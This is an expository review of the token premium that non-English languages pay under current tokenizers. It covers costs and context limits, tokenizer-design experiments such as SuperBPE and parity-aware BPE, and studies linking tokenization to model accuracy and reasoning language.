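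*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used 120 short texts that help beginners fix Python errors, translated into five languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest premium, 2.37, although it is the only one of the five written in Latin letters. Tamil followed at 2.09, then Hindi (1.72), Bengali (1.56) and Arabic (1.44). Yoruba marks tones with accents and puts dots under some letters, and the tokenizer's vocabulary probably has few tokens that contain these characters.

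The Yoruba figure is rough because the researchers used machine translation and checked the texts only for obvious faults. They also averaged the premium over the 120 items, so a short error message counts as much as a long explanation. Speakers of Hindi and Bengali reviewed the translations into those languages, so these figures can be compared with FLORES. On FLORES, GPT-4o's tokenizer gives 1.57 for Hindi and 1.72 for Bengali, almost exactly the reverse of the study's figures. The premium for a language can evidently shift by a tenth with the kind of text, enough to change the order of languages with similar premiums.

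Measurements on technical text can also understate the premium, because such text keeps words like *TypeError* in English. When Roy and colleagues kept only items whose letters were at least 75% Bengali, the premium rose from 1.65 to 2.11 for short phrases and from 1.50 to 1.79 for longer explanations.

Speakers of many Indian languages often type in Latin letters, which used to save tokens. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages per language that native speakers transcribed into Latin letters, GPT-4's tokenizer produced a quarter to a half as many tokens for the Latin version as for the original script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two versions take about the same number of tokens in most languages, and with Sarvam-30B's, the Latin version usually takes 9 to 37% more. Advice to write Hindi in Latin letters to save money is therefore out of date for these newer tokenizers.

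Speakers of smaller languages may benefit from a vocabulary built for another language. Camara reports that a vocabulary made from Portuguese text gave lower token premiums than every global tokenizer for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. The reduction was about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, two Indigenous languages of South America. Some of it may arise because premiums are measured relative to English, which a Portuguese vocabulary probably splits into more tokens.

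### Older and newer tokenizers from the same company

OpenAI doubled its vocabulary from about 100,000 entries for GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o. Sarvam AI went from 68,000 entries in Sarvam-1 to 262,000 in Sarvam-30B. Arimbur and colleagues' counts on FLORES allow a comparison, with each premium relative to the tokenizer's own English count:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
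|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |

A bigger vocabulary reduces token counts only for the languages that get the new entries. OpenAI's newer tokenizer removed most of the excess tokens relative to English for the large Indian languages, but it did little for Mizo and slightly increased the excess for Santali. English counts differ by only 1% between the old and new tokenizers, so the Santali text itself takes about 6% more tokens than before.

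Sarvam-1 was very good at the Indian scripts it covered and very poor at Arabic script, which Urdu uses. Sarvam-30B is slightly worse than Sarvam-1 on Hindi and Malayalam by this measure, but it keeps every language in the audit at 2.5 or below.

A newer model does not always come with a newer tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues compared the tokenizer files for DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models and found the same vocabulary and merges, with only some special tokens changed. Marathi still costs three times as much as English in V4. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI built on the French model Mistral-Nemo, has the same token counts as Mistral-Nemo, including 12.9 for Odia. Camara complains more generally that most models used outside the United States and China are adaptations of a few existing ones, and that adapting a model does not change its vocabulary.

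These comparisons don't show what OpenAI did to improve its tokenization of Hindi. A company releasing a new tokenizer can change the vocabulary size, training text and splitting rules all at once, and auditors can measure only the combined effect. Arnett and colleagues trained their own tokenizers, so they could change one factor at a time, which is a better way to look for causes.

### From a premium to a bill

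Arimbur and colleagues work out the cost of an imaginary customer-support service with 100,000 chats a month. In English each chat has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. At GPT-4o's list prices, $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that comes to

100,000 × (800 × $2.50 + 400 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $600

or about 56,640 rupees. For another language they multiply both input and output by the premium. The last two columns apply the same premium to a context window of 128,000 tokens, measured in equivalent English text, and to a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

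| Language | Premium | Monthly bill (rupees) | Room in the window | Time to write the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 56,640 | 128,000 | 8 seconds |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 89,145 | 81,000 | 13 seconds |
| Marathi | 1.82 | 102,829 | 70,000 | 15 seconds |
| Odia | 5.01 | 283,601 | 26,000 | 40 seconds |

The bill is an upper estimate for many real services, as Arimbur and colleagues acknowledge. Most companies put fixed instructions in front of each chat, and English instructions cost the same for every customer. If the service adds 1,600 tokens of English instructions to each chat, at another $400 a month, English costs $1,000 and Marathi about $1,490, and the ratio falls from 1.82 to 1.49. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, which providers charge as output, and any reasoning in English carries no premium either.

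The choice of model often affects cost more than the language does. Marathi costs three times as much as English on the cheaper of the two DeepSeek models compared, but at 20,384 rupees it is still well below the price of English on GPT-4o. Odia on Sarvam 105B costs about 5,100 rupees. The extra cost of using a language other than English matters most to a company that has already chosen a model or needs an expensive one.

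Individual requests cost so little that most users would not notice the premium for languages that need more tokens. Roy and colleagues put the extra input cost of Yoruba at 18 cents per 1,000 requests, for texts of around 50 English tokens. The extra cost adds up for a company that handles millions of requests, and for anyone translating training data, where 100,000 English tokens become 237,000 in Yoruba.

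In languages with a high token premium, long documents and conversations fill the context window sooner, and once the window is full the model has to work without part of the text. A co-founder of the Indian venture fund Activate AI, quoted by IT之家, gives the example of tutoring, where a good teacher remembers a student's earlier mistakes and which explanations the student has already heard. Today's windows can hold a single question or news article in almost any language, so the failures that Ahia and colleagues saw with 4,096 tokens are much rarer.

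Waiting time is harder to estimate from a token count. Most chat services show the reply as the model generates it, so users only notice slow generation when they read faster than the text appears. At 50 tokens a second and about 1.3 tokens per word, a model generates about 38 English words a second, far faster than anyone reads. In Odia it generates the equivalent of about 8 words a second, which is still comfortable, but in Santali it generates fewer than 3, and a fast reader would have to wait. A program that needs the whole reply before it can continue has to wait for the full generation time in every language.

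Electricity use should also rise with the premium. Token counts give only a rough estimate of the amount, because the electricity used per token depends on the model, the hardware and how many requests the provider processes together.

Token prices and counts also don't measure the quality of the answers. If the support service solved 90 out of 100 problems in English and only 60 out of 100 in Odia, each solved problem would cost 7.5 times as much in Odia, not five. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for fair pricing and multilingual benchmarks. The investor from Activate AI wants the large AI companies to publish what tasks of equal difficulty cost in each language, which would account for both token use and answer quality.

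## Why some languages need more tokens: experiments on tokenizers alone

Audits of commercial tokenizers can measure the causes of token premiums only in combination. To separate them, Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on text in a single language, and counted the tokens each one needed for the FLORES sentences. In the main comparison, every language had 300 megabytes of training text and the same vocabulary size. Because each language had its own vocabulary, English could not take space from Burmese.

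### One tokenizer per language

The gaps between languages were much smaller than in commercial tokenizers, but they did not disappear. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025) reports that, with GPT-4's shared tokenizer, a sentence takes an average of 50 tokens in Latin-script languages, 342 in Santali's Ol Chiki script and 357 in the Burmese script. Arnett and colleagues estimate that a Burmese tokenizer of the right size could encode all the FLORES sentences in 52,000 tokens, or about 26 per sentence. An English tokenizer can reach the same total with a different vocabulary size. The totals they later tried to equalise across languages ranged from 50,000 to 74,000. Outliers aside, this range suggests premiums closer to 1.5 than to 5.

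BPE needed the fewest tokens and Unigram somewhat more, but with both algorithms the counts varied widely between languages. The choice of algorithm seems to matter more when languages share a vocabulary. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) reports that Unigram needed 39.6% more tokens than BPE on text in five languages, about twice the gap on English alone.

Larger vocabularies lowered token counts in every language, but the spread between languages was not significantly narrower at the largest vocabulary size than at the smallest. Giving languages with a high byte premium proportionally more training text made no difference either.

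Arnett and colleagues then looked for features that predict a language's token count. With a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, the best predictor was the overlap between the tokens in the training text and those in the test sentences, which accounted for 24% of the variation. The length of the tokens used accounted for 17%, and the proportion of spaces in the text for 16%. The three together account for only 30%, because they partly account for the same variation. Token length also says little about why counts differ, since a text made of longer tokens has fewer of them by definition.

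The overlap result raised the possibility that poor or unusual web text caused some of the high counts. To test this, the researchers retrained tokenizers for seven languages with especially high counts, including Khmer, Maltese and Japanese, on text that matched English text in content. Counts fell by only about 1%. This is limited evidence that the original training text was not the cause, because the new text did not significantly raise the overlap.

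### Bytes and scripts

BPE usually starts from bytes, so a Hindi letter needs two merges before it is a single token and an English letter needs none. These extra merges take up little of the vocabulary, since an alphabet of a hundred letters needs at most a few hundred of them and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. In the experiment with separate tokenizers, languages with longer byte encodings tended to need slightly fewer tokens, about 4% fewer for each increase of one in the byte premium. Languages in the Latin alphabet needed more tokens than those in Cyrillic.

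Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, tested this directly by replacing the bytes with an encoding that writes every character as two starting tokens. The first token identifies a block of characters that share a script and a broad type, such as Devanagari letters, and the second gives the character's position within the block. The encoding divides very large blocks, such as the 98,687 Chinese characters, into smaller ones. It needs 468 block tokens and 1,448 position tokens. A Hindi letter starts as two tokens instead of three, and an English letter as two instead of one.

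Merging works as in BPE, except that the two halves of a character must join before either can join anything else. This rule prevents tokens that contain a whole character and a fragment of the next one. GPT-4o's vocabulary has 874 such tokens.

They trained tokenizers with 256,000 merges on multilingual web text, using both encodings and several sets of pretokenization rules. The results below are in tokens per character:

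| Language | Bytes per character | Bytes, GPT-4's rules | Bytes, GPT-4o's rules | New encoding, GPT-4o's rules | New encoding, its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.51 | 0.506 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.323 |
| Thai | 2.68 | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.336 |
| Punjabi | 2.54 | 0.605 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.496 |
| Chinese | 2.69 | 0.624 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.654 |
| Russian | 1.81 | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
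| English | 1.01 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

The two encodings give identical token counts to three decimal places when they use the same pretokenization rules. The new encoding therefore saves almost no tokens for these languages, and with its own, simpler rules, Thai needs 6% more tokens and Chinese 4% more. It might help a script that has no entries of its own in a vocabulary, because each character would fall back to two tokens instead of three. The experiment did not test this, because all twelve languages had plenty of training text.

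The pretokenization rules, which a designer can change very easily, had a much larger effect. GPT-4's rules split words at the marks that many Asian scripts use for vowels, and later merges cannot rejoin the pieces. Hindi needed 56% more tokens with these rules than with GPT-4o's, Thai 35% more and Punjabi 22% more. This helps explain why the Hindi premium fell by a factor of three, from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's. If the effect was as large in OpenAI's own vocabularies, the new rules account for a factor of about 1.6 and the bigger, differently trained vocabulary for a factor of about 2.

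### Words and spaces

If a tokenizer always splits at spaces, it needs at least one token per word, however large its vocabulary. Arnett and colleagues print one FLORES sentence, about a new diagnostic chip from Stanford, in three languages. It has 43 words in English, 44 in Scottish Gaelic and 28 in Finnish. The Finnish *mustesuihkutulostimilla* means "with inkjet printers". For languages that put spaces between words, a premium therefore has two parts:

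token premium = (words ÷ words in English) × (tokens per word ÷ tokens per word in English)

For Finnish the first part is 28/43, or 0.65, though this is a rough value because it comes from a single sentence. The second part is about 2.4 by Ovcharov's counts, because long Finnish words are rare and tokenizers split them into several pieces. The product is 1.6, within the range of 1.56 to 2.00 that Silfverström found in commercial models. With an unlimited vocabulary the second part would be 1, and Finnish would need fewer tokens than English.

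The number of words a language uses has more effect on its token count as the tokenizer's vocabulary grows. The proportion of spaces accounted for 2% of the variation between languages at 16,384 entries, 16% at 65,536 and 25% at 262,144. A small vocabulary splits most words into pieces, whereas a large one has single tokens for most common words, so the token count depends more on how many words there are.

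Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, removed this limit by letting tokens span several words. Their method has two stages:

1. Train ordinary BPE, with splits at spaces, up to a chosen number of entries, for example 180,000 out of 200,000.
2. Stop splitting at spaces and continue merging the most frequent pairs until the vocabulary is full. The later entries can be phrases such as "by the way".

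If BPE training ignores spaces from the beginning, it produces many tokens that join the end of one word to the start of the next, and it compresses text less well than the two-stage method.

On mainly English text, ordinary BPE with 200,000 entries reached 4.45 bytes per token. Even with every word in its vocabulary, it could not exceed 4.68, the average length of a word in the test text. SuperBPE with the same vocabulary size reached 6.63 bytes per token, using 33% fewer tokens, when it switched to its second stage at 80,000 entries. Switching at 180,000 saves fewer tokens but gave better English models. The section on models trained alike except for the tokenizer covers model quality.

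When Arnett and colleagues trained such tokenizers for their sample of languages, token counts fell at every vocabulary size. They also report a smaller spread between languages, but in their tests the difference is not significant at 131,072 and 262,144 entries, the sizes closest to those of commercial vocabularies. The share of variation explained by spaces fell from 16% to 6% at 65,536 entries. They suspect that 300 megabytes of text may be too little to learn long tokens well.

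The savings from letting tokens cross spaces depend on how a language builds its words. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, trained a 40,000-entry tokenizer twice on the same text, once with ordinary BPE and once with the last merges allowed to cross spaces. The second version needed 14.2% fewer tokens for Hindi, 10.8% for French, 8.8% for English, 5.0% for German and 3.0% for Marathi. Hindi has many short, separate function words, such as *ka* and *hai*, which combine easily with their neighbours. Marathi attaches many of the equivalents to the noun or verb, so its words are already long and its phrases repeat less often, which limits what merging across spaces can save.

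### Competition for a shared vocabulary

When languages share a vocabulary, BPE gives the most entries to those with the most training text. Training on equal amounts of text from each language would not be enough to equalise token counts, because languages also differ in how many entries they need.

Arnett and colleagues measured how large a vocabulary each language needs. For each language they fitted a curve to its token counts at different vocabulary sizes, used it to predict the size that would reach a target total, and trained a tokenizer of that size. The variance between languages fell by about 85%. Part of this reduction came from limiting languages that could have used fewer tokens. The spread was smallest at a target of 69,000 tokens, a third more than the 52,000 that English can reach. At lower targets, some languages stayed above the target even with a vocabulary of 262,144 entries.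 The researchers estimate that tokenizers with tokens that span words could bring languages close to equality at totals between 48,000 and 57,000, but they did not train those tokenizers.

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, build the allocation into the training of a shared vocabulary. Suppose the training text contains the English pair *t* + *h* 9,000 times and the commonest Amharic pair 400 times. Ordinary BPE merges *t* and *h*. Their algorithm works differently:

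1. It tokenizes a small set of parallel sentences in every language with the merges learned so far. Suppose they take 300 tokens in English and 800 in Amharic.
2. It picks the language with the highest count, here Amharic, and counts pairs only in the Amharic training text.
3. It merges the most frequent of those pairs, applies the merge to the text of all languages, and returns to step 1.

Amharic keeps gaining entries until another language has the highest token count. The method changes only how the vocabulary is built, and the finished tokenizer splits text exactly as an ordinary BPE tokenizer does. Even with only 100 parallel sentences per language, the method removed most of the inequality.

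The researchers measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. A value of 0.064 means that two languages picked at random differ on average by about 13% of the mean token count, and 0.007 means about 1.4%. The tokenizers below all have 128,000 entries, and the last column compares their total token counts for the parallel test sentences in all languages.

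| Training text | Languages | Gini, ordinary BPE | Gini, parity-aware BPE | Change in total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2, uneven shares | 30 | 0.064 | 0.007 | about 0 |
| mC4, uneven shares | 30 | 0.067 | 0.027 | +1% |
| mC4, equal shares | 30 | 0.051 | 0.027 | +3% |
| mC4, uneven shares | 60 | 0.144 | 0.083 | +5% |

FineWeb2 and mC4 are large collections of web text. Giving each language the same number of documents in mC4 reduced inequality by about a quarter, from 0.067 to 0.051, even with ordinary BPE. A language's share of the training text therefore contributes to its premium and is easy to change, but its effect was modest in this test. The effect could be larger in a commercial tokenizer, because the "uneven" mixture was already more balanced than raw web data.

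The results are less encouraging for 60 languages, where two random languages still differ by about 17% of the average and the total number of tokens rises by 5%. An entry chosen to help the worst-off language often helps no other, so the languages that lose entries lose more in total than the others gain. The losses fall mainly on languages with a lot of text, such as English. A milder version builds half the vocabulary with ordinary BPE and half with the parity rule. Its Gini coefficient was 0.100, with only about 1% more tokens. The algorithm also can't compress a language below its number of pretokenized pieces, so Foroutan and colleagues suggest combining it with multi-word tokens.

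Modular vocabularies are another way to reduce the competition. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) builds a vocabulary for 21 languages from which a developer can extract the part for one language. The extracted part compresses text as well as an independently trained tokenizer and uses a fraction of the full vocabulary. This suits a company that serves a few languages, but a general chatbot still needs all the parts.

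### How far the gaps can close

Arimbur and colleagues at the Indian company Havon AI made the most ambitious attempt so far to improve tokenization for many languages at once. They trained a tokenizer on about 200 languages, with pretokenization rules that keep vowel signs attached to their letters. They set the amount of text for each language by hand: 120 million characters for English, 30 million for each of 22 Indian languages, 10 million for each of about 56 other major languages and 2 million for each of the rest. They reserved the last part of the vocabulary for merges across spaces.

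With the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's tokenizer (200,019 entries), this tokenizer uses fewer tokens on 161 of the 204 FLORES languages. It uses 6% fewer on English and 26% fewer on the median Indian language. Without the multi-word stage, a tokenizer of the same size uses 9% more tokens than GPT-4o's on English and uses fewer on only 133 languages.

The multi-word stage makes the gaps between languages wider, however. The premiums below, calculated from the study's counts and the Indian audit described earlier, are relative to each tokenizer's own English count:

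| Language | GPT-4o (200,019 entries) | Subwords only (262,144) | With multi-word tokens (262,144) | With multi-word tokens (524,288) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Marathi | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Odia | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 13.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Multi-word tokens slightly reduce the number of tokens needed for Marathi text, but they reduce it much more for English. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one cares about each language's token count or the gap between languages.

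Several languages lose efficiency in exchange for these gains. At GPT-4o's vocabulary size, German needs 21% more tokens than with GPT-4o's tokenizer, Russian 15%, Chinese 11% and French 10%. Khmer needs 15% more than with the subword-only version of the same size, because it has no spaces between words and loses subword entries to phrases in other languages. Computer code also needed more tokens. Java took 28% more than with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but adding code in 15 programming languages to the training text cut the excess to 9%.

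Arimbur and colleagues also tried tripling the training text for the 44 languages that still did worse than with GPT-4o's tokenizer. This raised the number of languages on which their tokenizer beat GPT-4o's from 160 to 185, but eight others fell behind, including Greek, Finnish, Korean, Polish and Swedish, and English and the Indian languages lost some of their savings. They conclude that in a vocabulary of fixed size, compressing one language better means compressing another less well. With 524,288 entries, their tokenizer beats GPT-4o's on every language but German, but that vocabulary is 2.6 times as large, and a model needs a vector for every entry.

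A language's token premium depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a different subword vocabulary can avoid much of it. The subword-only version removed more than nine-tenths of the excess over English that GPT-4o's tokenizer produces for Santali and Odia, about four-fifths for Marathi and a little over half for Hindi. Its vocabulary is 31% larger than GPT-4o's, which helped, but far too little to explain the change in Santali. Premiums of 5 or 14 therefore result mostly from choices about training text, vocabulary allocation and splitting rules.

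The causes of the remaining premiums, roughly 1.2 to 2 in these four languages, are harder to identify. Even after Arnett and colleagues changed the vocabulary sizes and removed the barrier at spaces, they found that token counts still depended on how many characters a language needs for the same content, which a tokenizer designer cannot change. FLORES consists of translations from English, which may be wordier than original writing in the other languages and so may make the premiums look larger. Some of the remainder still results from a choice, since Arimbur and colleagues gave English four times as much text as Hindi and sixty times as much as the smallest languages.

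It looks feasible to give thirty languages nearly equal token counts for the same text with almost no increase in total tokens. Doing this for two hundred languages with a vocabulary of 200,000 entries would probably make English, German and code take noticeably more tokens. A company whose customers mostly write English and code would then pay more in total, which may be why the large differences between languages have lasted so long.

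## Accuracy and reasoning across languages: studies of finished models

Language models may give worse answers, as well as cost more to use, in languages that need more tokens. Many researchers have tested this by asking existing models the same questions in several languages and checking whether scores fall as token counts rise.

According to *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), a 2021 study by Rust and others introduced fertility, the number of tokens per word, as a measure of tokenizer quality. The study found that fertility correlated with task performance in multilingual masked models, which fill in blanks in a text. The result needed testing again because today's chatbots are decoder-only models, which write text from left to right.

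### Fertility and exam scores

Lundin and colleagues used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in five subjects that native speakers translated into 16 African languages. They tested eleven models, mostly from 2024, and calculated fertility for all except OpenAI's o1, whose tokenizer is unpublished. For each model and subject, they fitted a straight line relating the model's accuracy in each language to that language's fertility.

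All 50 lines sloped downwards. For each additional token per word, accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points on the steepest line, which was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, and by 0.2 on the flattest. Individually, 24 of the 50 slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running 50 tests. Fertility accounted for between 24% and 52% of the variation in accuracy in the 24 significant cases, but for less than 10% in 14 of the 50. Lundin and colleagues' workshop abstract states that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy", which is too strong for these numbers. The shared downward direction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 50 lines use the same few languages.

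Because the researchers fitted a separate line for each model and subject, differences between models or subjects can't produce the pattern. They did not control for any differences between the languages, such as how much text in each language a model had learned from.

They also compared average accuracy in English with average accuracy in the African languages. Six of the eleven models give the range:

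| Model | English (%) | African languages (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.6 | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4 | 54.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8 | 51.1 | 34.7 |
| Phi-4 | 77.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and they have the smallest gaps of the eleven. The most useful comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share a base model and vocabulary and so received each question as the same tokens. R1 still scored 13 points higher than V3 in the African languages, and only 1.6 points higher in English. At least a third of V3's gap was therefore not a fixed consequence of its tokenizer. The prompt told every model to reply with only the answer letter, so V3 had to answer at once while R1 could reason first. V3 might also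 have closed some of the gap if it had been allowed to reason first.

Chiu ran a similar test on seven open decoder-only models, using scores on a harder exam, MMLU-ProX, in 11 languages. Chiu controlled for each model's size and general ability. Fertility narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), and missed it by more (p = 0.14) when Chiu added the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a stand-in for the amount of training text. When the stand-in was instead the share of the vocabulary in the language's script, fertility was clearly significant. The result therefore depends on how one estimates the amount of training text. Fertility was also a poor measure for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words.

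Another tokenizer metric, the share of words kept as single tokens, predicted scores much better. Chiu found that a language one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 5.7 points higher. With the Wikipedia control, the difference was 4.3 points and still significant. It also held when Chiu left out Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In English alone, across 22 models, no metric predicted benchmark scores once Chiu corrected for the number of tests, which agrees with the negative result of Lopardo and colleagues.

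Chiu then looked at five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all with the same tokenizer, which keeps 64% of English words whole but only 4% of Hindi words. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. The comparison, which Chiu calls a controlled experiment, controls only for differences between model families. All five sizes were trained on the same mixture of text, so Hindi was short of both training text and vocabulary entries in each.

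Fertility does not seem to explain whether worked examples in the prompt help. Ovcharov gave seven models a news classification task in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech, with and without examples. In all four languages, the examples made Llama 4 Maverick worse and Qwen3 32B better, although Llama's tokenizer has the lowest fertility for Ukrainian and Qwen's has the highest.

More recent models show a smaller accuracy gap between languages, at least among those with plenty of text. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, on 25 questions from PISA, the international school test for 15-year-olds, in 43 official translations. At high reasoning effort, the models averaged 95.7% and 96.6% respectively. They scored 99.2% and 100% in Georgian, which has its own script, and 90.4% and 88.0% in Greek. Across all effort settings, they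 still tended to score lower in languages that cost more to process, with correlations of −0.34 for GPT and −0.48 for Claude. One question is worth four points, so small differences between languages mean little. The benchmark includes none of the African languages that Lundin and colleagues tested.

### Training data as a common cause

A language with little text on the web is likely to get few vocabulary entries and little training. Its fertility would be high and its accuracy low even if fertility had no effect on accuracy.

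Suppose that accuracy depends only on the amount of training text, and that ten times as much text adds 10 points. Six invented languages might then look like this:

| Language | Training text (GB) | Tokens per word | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1.3 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 1.6 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 2.0 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 2.2 | 60 |
| E | 10 | 2.8 | 60 |
| F | 1 | 3.1 | 50 |

A straight line fitted to these data loses 14 percentage points of accuracy for each additional token per word, with a correlation of −0.94. This slope is as steep as many of the real ones. But B and C have the same accuracy despite different fertility, as do D and E. If the developer gave F a new vocabulary that halved its fertility and retrained the model on the same text, accuracy in F would stay at 50%.

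Researchers can rarely look for pairs like B and C when studying real models, because developers seldom publish how much text they used in each language. Wikipedia counts are a rough substitute, since training text also includes web pages, books and code in other proportions. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect the tokenizer, scarce data or both.

Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested the data explanation directly in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which add a separate piece to a word for each grammatical feature, with fusional languages such as Spanish, which pack several features into one ending. Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Across 1,989 small models, each trained on one language with matched numbers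 of tokens, perplexity was higher for the agglutinative languages.

The tokenizer explained little of the difference in perplexity between languages. On the same sentences, the agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens, and a language's token count did not predict its perplexity. A measure of how evenly the tokenizer used its vocabulary accounted for 3% of the variation in perplexity, while the type of language accounted for 10%.

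When files are the same size, a language with a byte premium of 3 gets only a third as much content as English, so Arnett and Bergen then used a second set of small models whose training text had been scaled up by the byte premium. Average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that unequal amounts of data, not grammar, explain the difference in performance.

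Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, accept that byte premiums matter but reject the conclusion. The two sets of models also differed in their languages, tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and training text, and any of these could have narrowed the gap. A p-value of 0.077 is weak evidence that no gap exists, because if there were none, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up only about one time in 13. They add that perplexities from different tokenizers and different test sentences are not comparable. A cleaner test would train two models per language that differ only in whether the text is scaled by the byte premium.

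Another cause they propose is that in agglutinative languages more tokens can plausibly follow any given token, which makes the next one harder to guess. Of 21 European languages, Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian had the most varied continuations and English had the least varied. They did not check whether this variety predicts a model's errors. If it does, the tokenizer would matter after all, because the number of possible continuations depends on where it splits words.

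Scarce data remains the more plausible main cause of the gaps in exam scores, partly because R1 did so much better than V3 on the same tokens. Arnett and Bergen's experiment does not establish this for chatbots, since it measured next-token prediction in small models that were each trained on one language. To separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce data, researchers have to change the tokenizer and keep the training text the same, as the studies in the next section do.

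### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

Open reasoning models mostly write their intermediate steps in English, even when the question and answer are in another language. Many users would prefer to read the reasoning in their own language. A researcher can request that language in the prompt or start the model's reasoning in it. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes starting with a translation of "Ok, let me think step by step".

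*When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling the language a model reasons in lowers accuracy. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, found that reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the local language. The gap was widest in languages with the fewest resources, and the strongest models depended less on English.

These comparisons put other languages at a disadvantage, because developers train models to reason almost entirely on English examples. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) gave models similar training for reasoning in English and in other languages. They translated about 500,000 worked examples into five languages and trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model for each language, on about 10 billion tokens each. Both versions saw questions and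 answers in that language, but one learned to reason in it and the other in English. The first two columns of results average five benchmarks, and the last two give only the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students.

| Language | Own-language reasoning (%) | English reasoning (%) | AIME, own language (%) | AIME, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 61.3 |
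| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 |

The average gap is 2 to 3.5 points. Earlier work with much less training in each language found a gap of about 19% on the AIME. The distance between Swahili and the four larger languages also shrank with more training, from roughly 18% at 100 million tokens to 7% at 10 billion. The tokenizer was the same throughout, so most of the original gap fits the definition of a training artefact.

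The tokenizer may still contribute to the remaining gap. The researchers dropped every example longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed more examples in languages that need more tokens, such as Swahili. The Swahili model may therefore have seen less of the long reasoning that hard competition problems need, though the researchers did not test this. They found that copying the middle layers of an English reasoning model into the Swahili one closed 60% of the average gap, while the model still reasoned in Swahili. The same step closed more than 80% of the gap in French and German but only 27% in Chinese.

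Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can also change the language a model reasons in if the model knows that language well enough. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for reasoning in Japanese. Without extra training on Japanese text beforehand, the model used Japanese in only 3% of its reasoning even after 15,000 steps. A version with that training switched completely within a few hundred steps. It matched English-reasoning models on most English tests but did worse on the Japanese ones, probably because most of its practice problems were in English. It also did worse on tests of Japanese social norms, so reasoning in Japanese brought no cultural advantage by itself. In a larger study, *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), rewarding English reasoning partly made up for a model's weakness in the user's language.

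### Shorter reasoning and cheaper tokens

Some users believe that Chinese saves tokens because it packs more meaning into each character. The number of reasoning tokens depends on two things:

reasoning tokens ÷ reasoning tokens in English = token premium × relative length

Relative length is how long the model's reasoning in another language would be after translation into English, divided by the length of the reasoning it writes in English. Different training could change relative length, because it depends on how much the model writes, whereas the token premium depends on the tokenizer.

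Sapenov and Savelka's token counts give an idea of the first factor. Claude used 2.7 times as many input tokens and twice as many output tokens for Thai questions as for English ones. Across the 43 languages, its input and output token counts were strongly correlated (0.95). Claude often reasoned in the language of the question, so the tokenizer would inflate both counts, but Claude reasoned in Russian for some Kazakh questions. For GPT-5.1, which hides its reasoning, the correlation was only 0.33.

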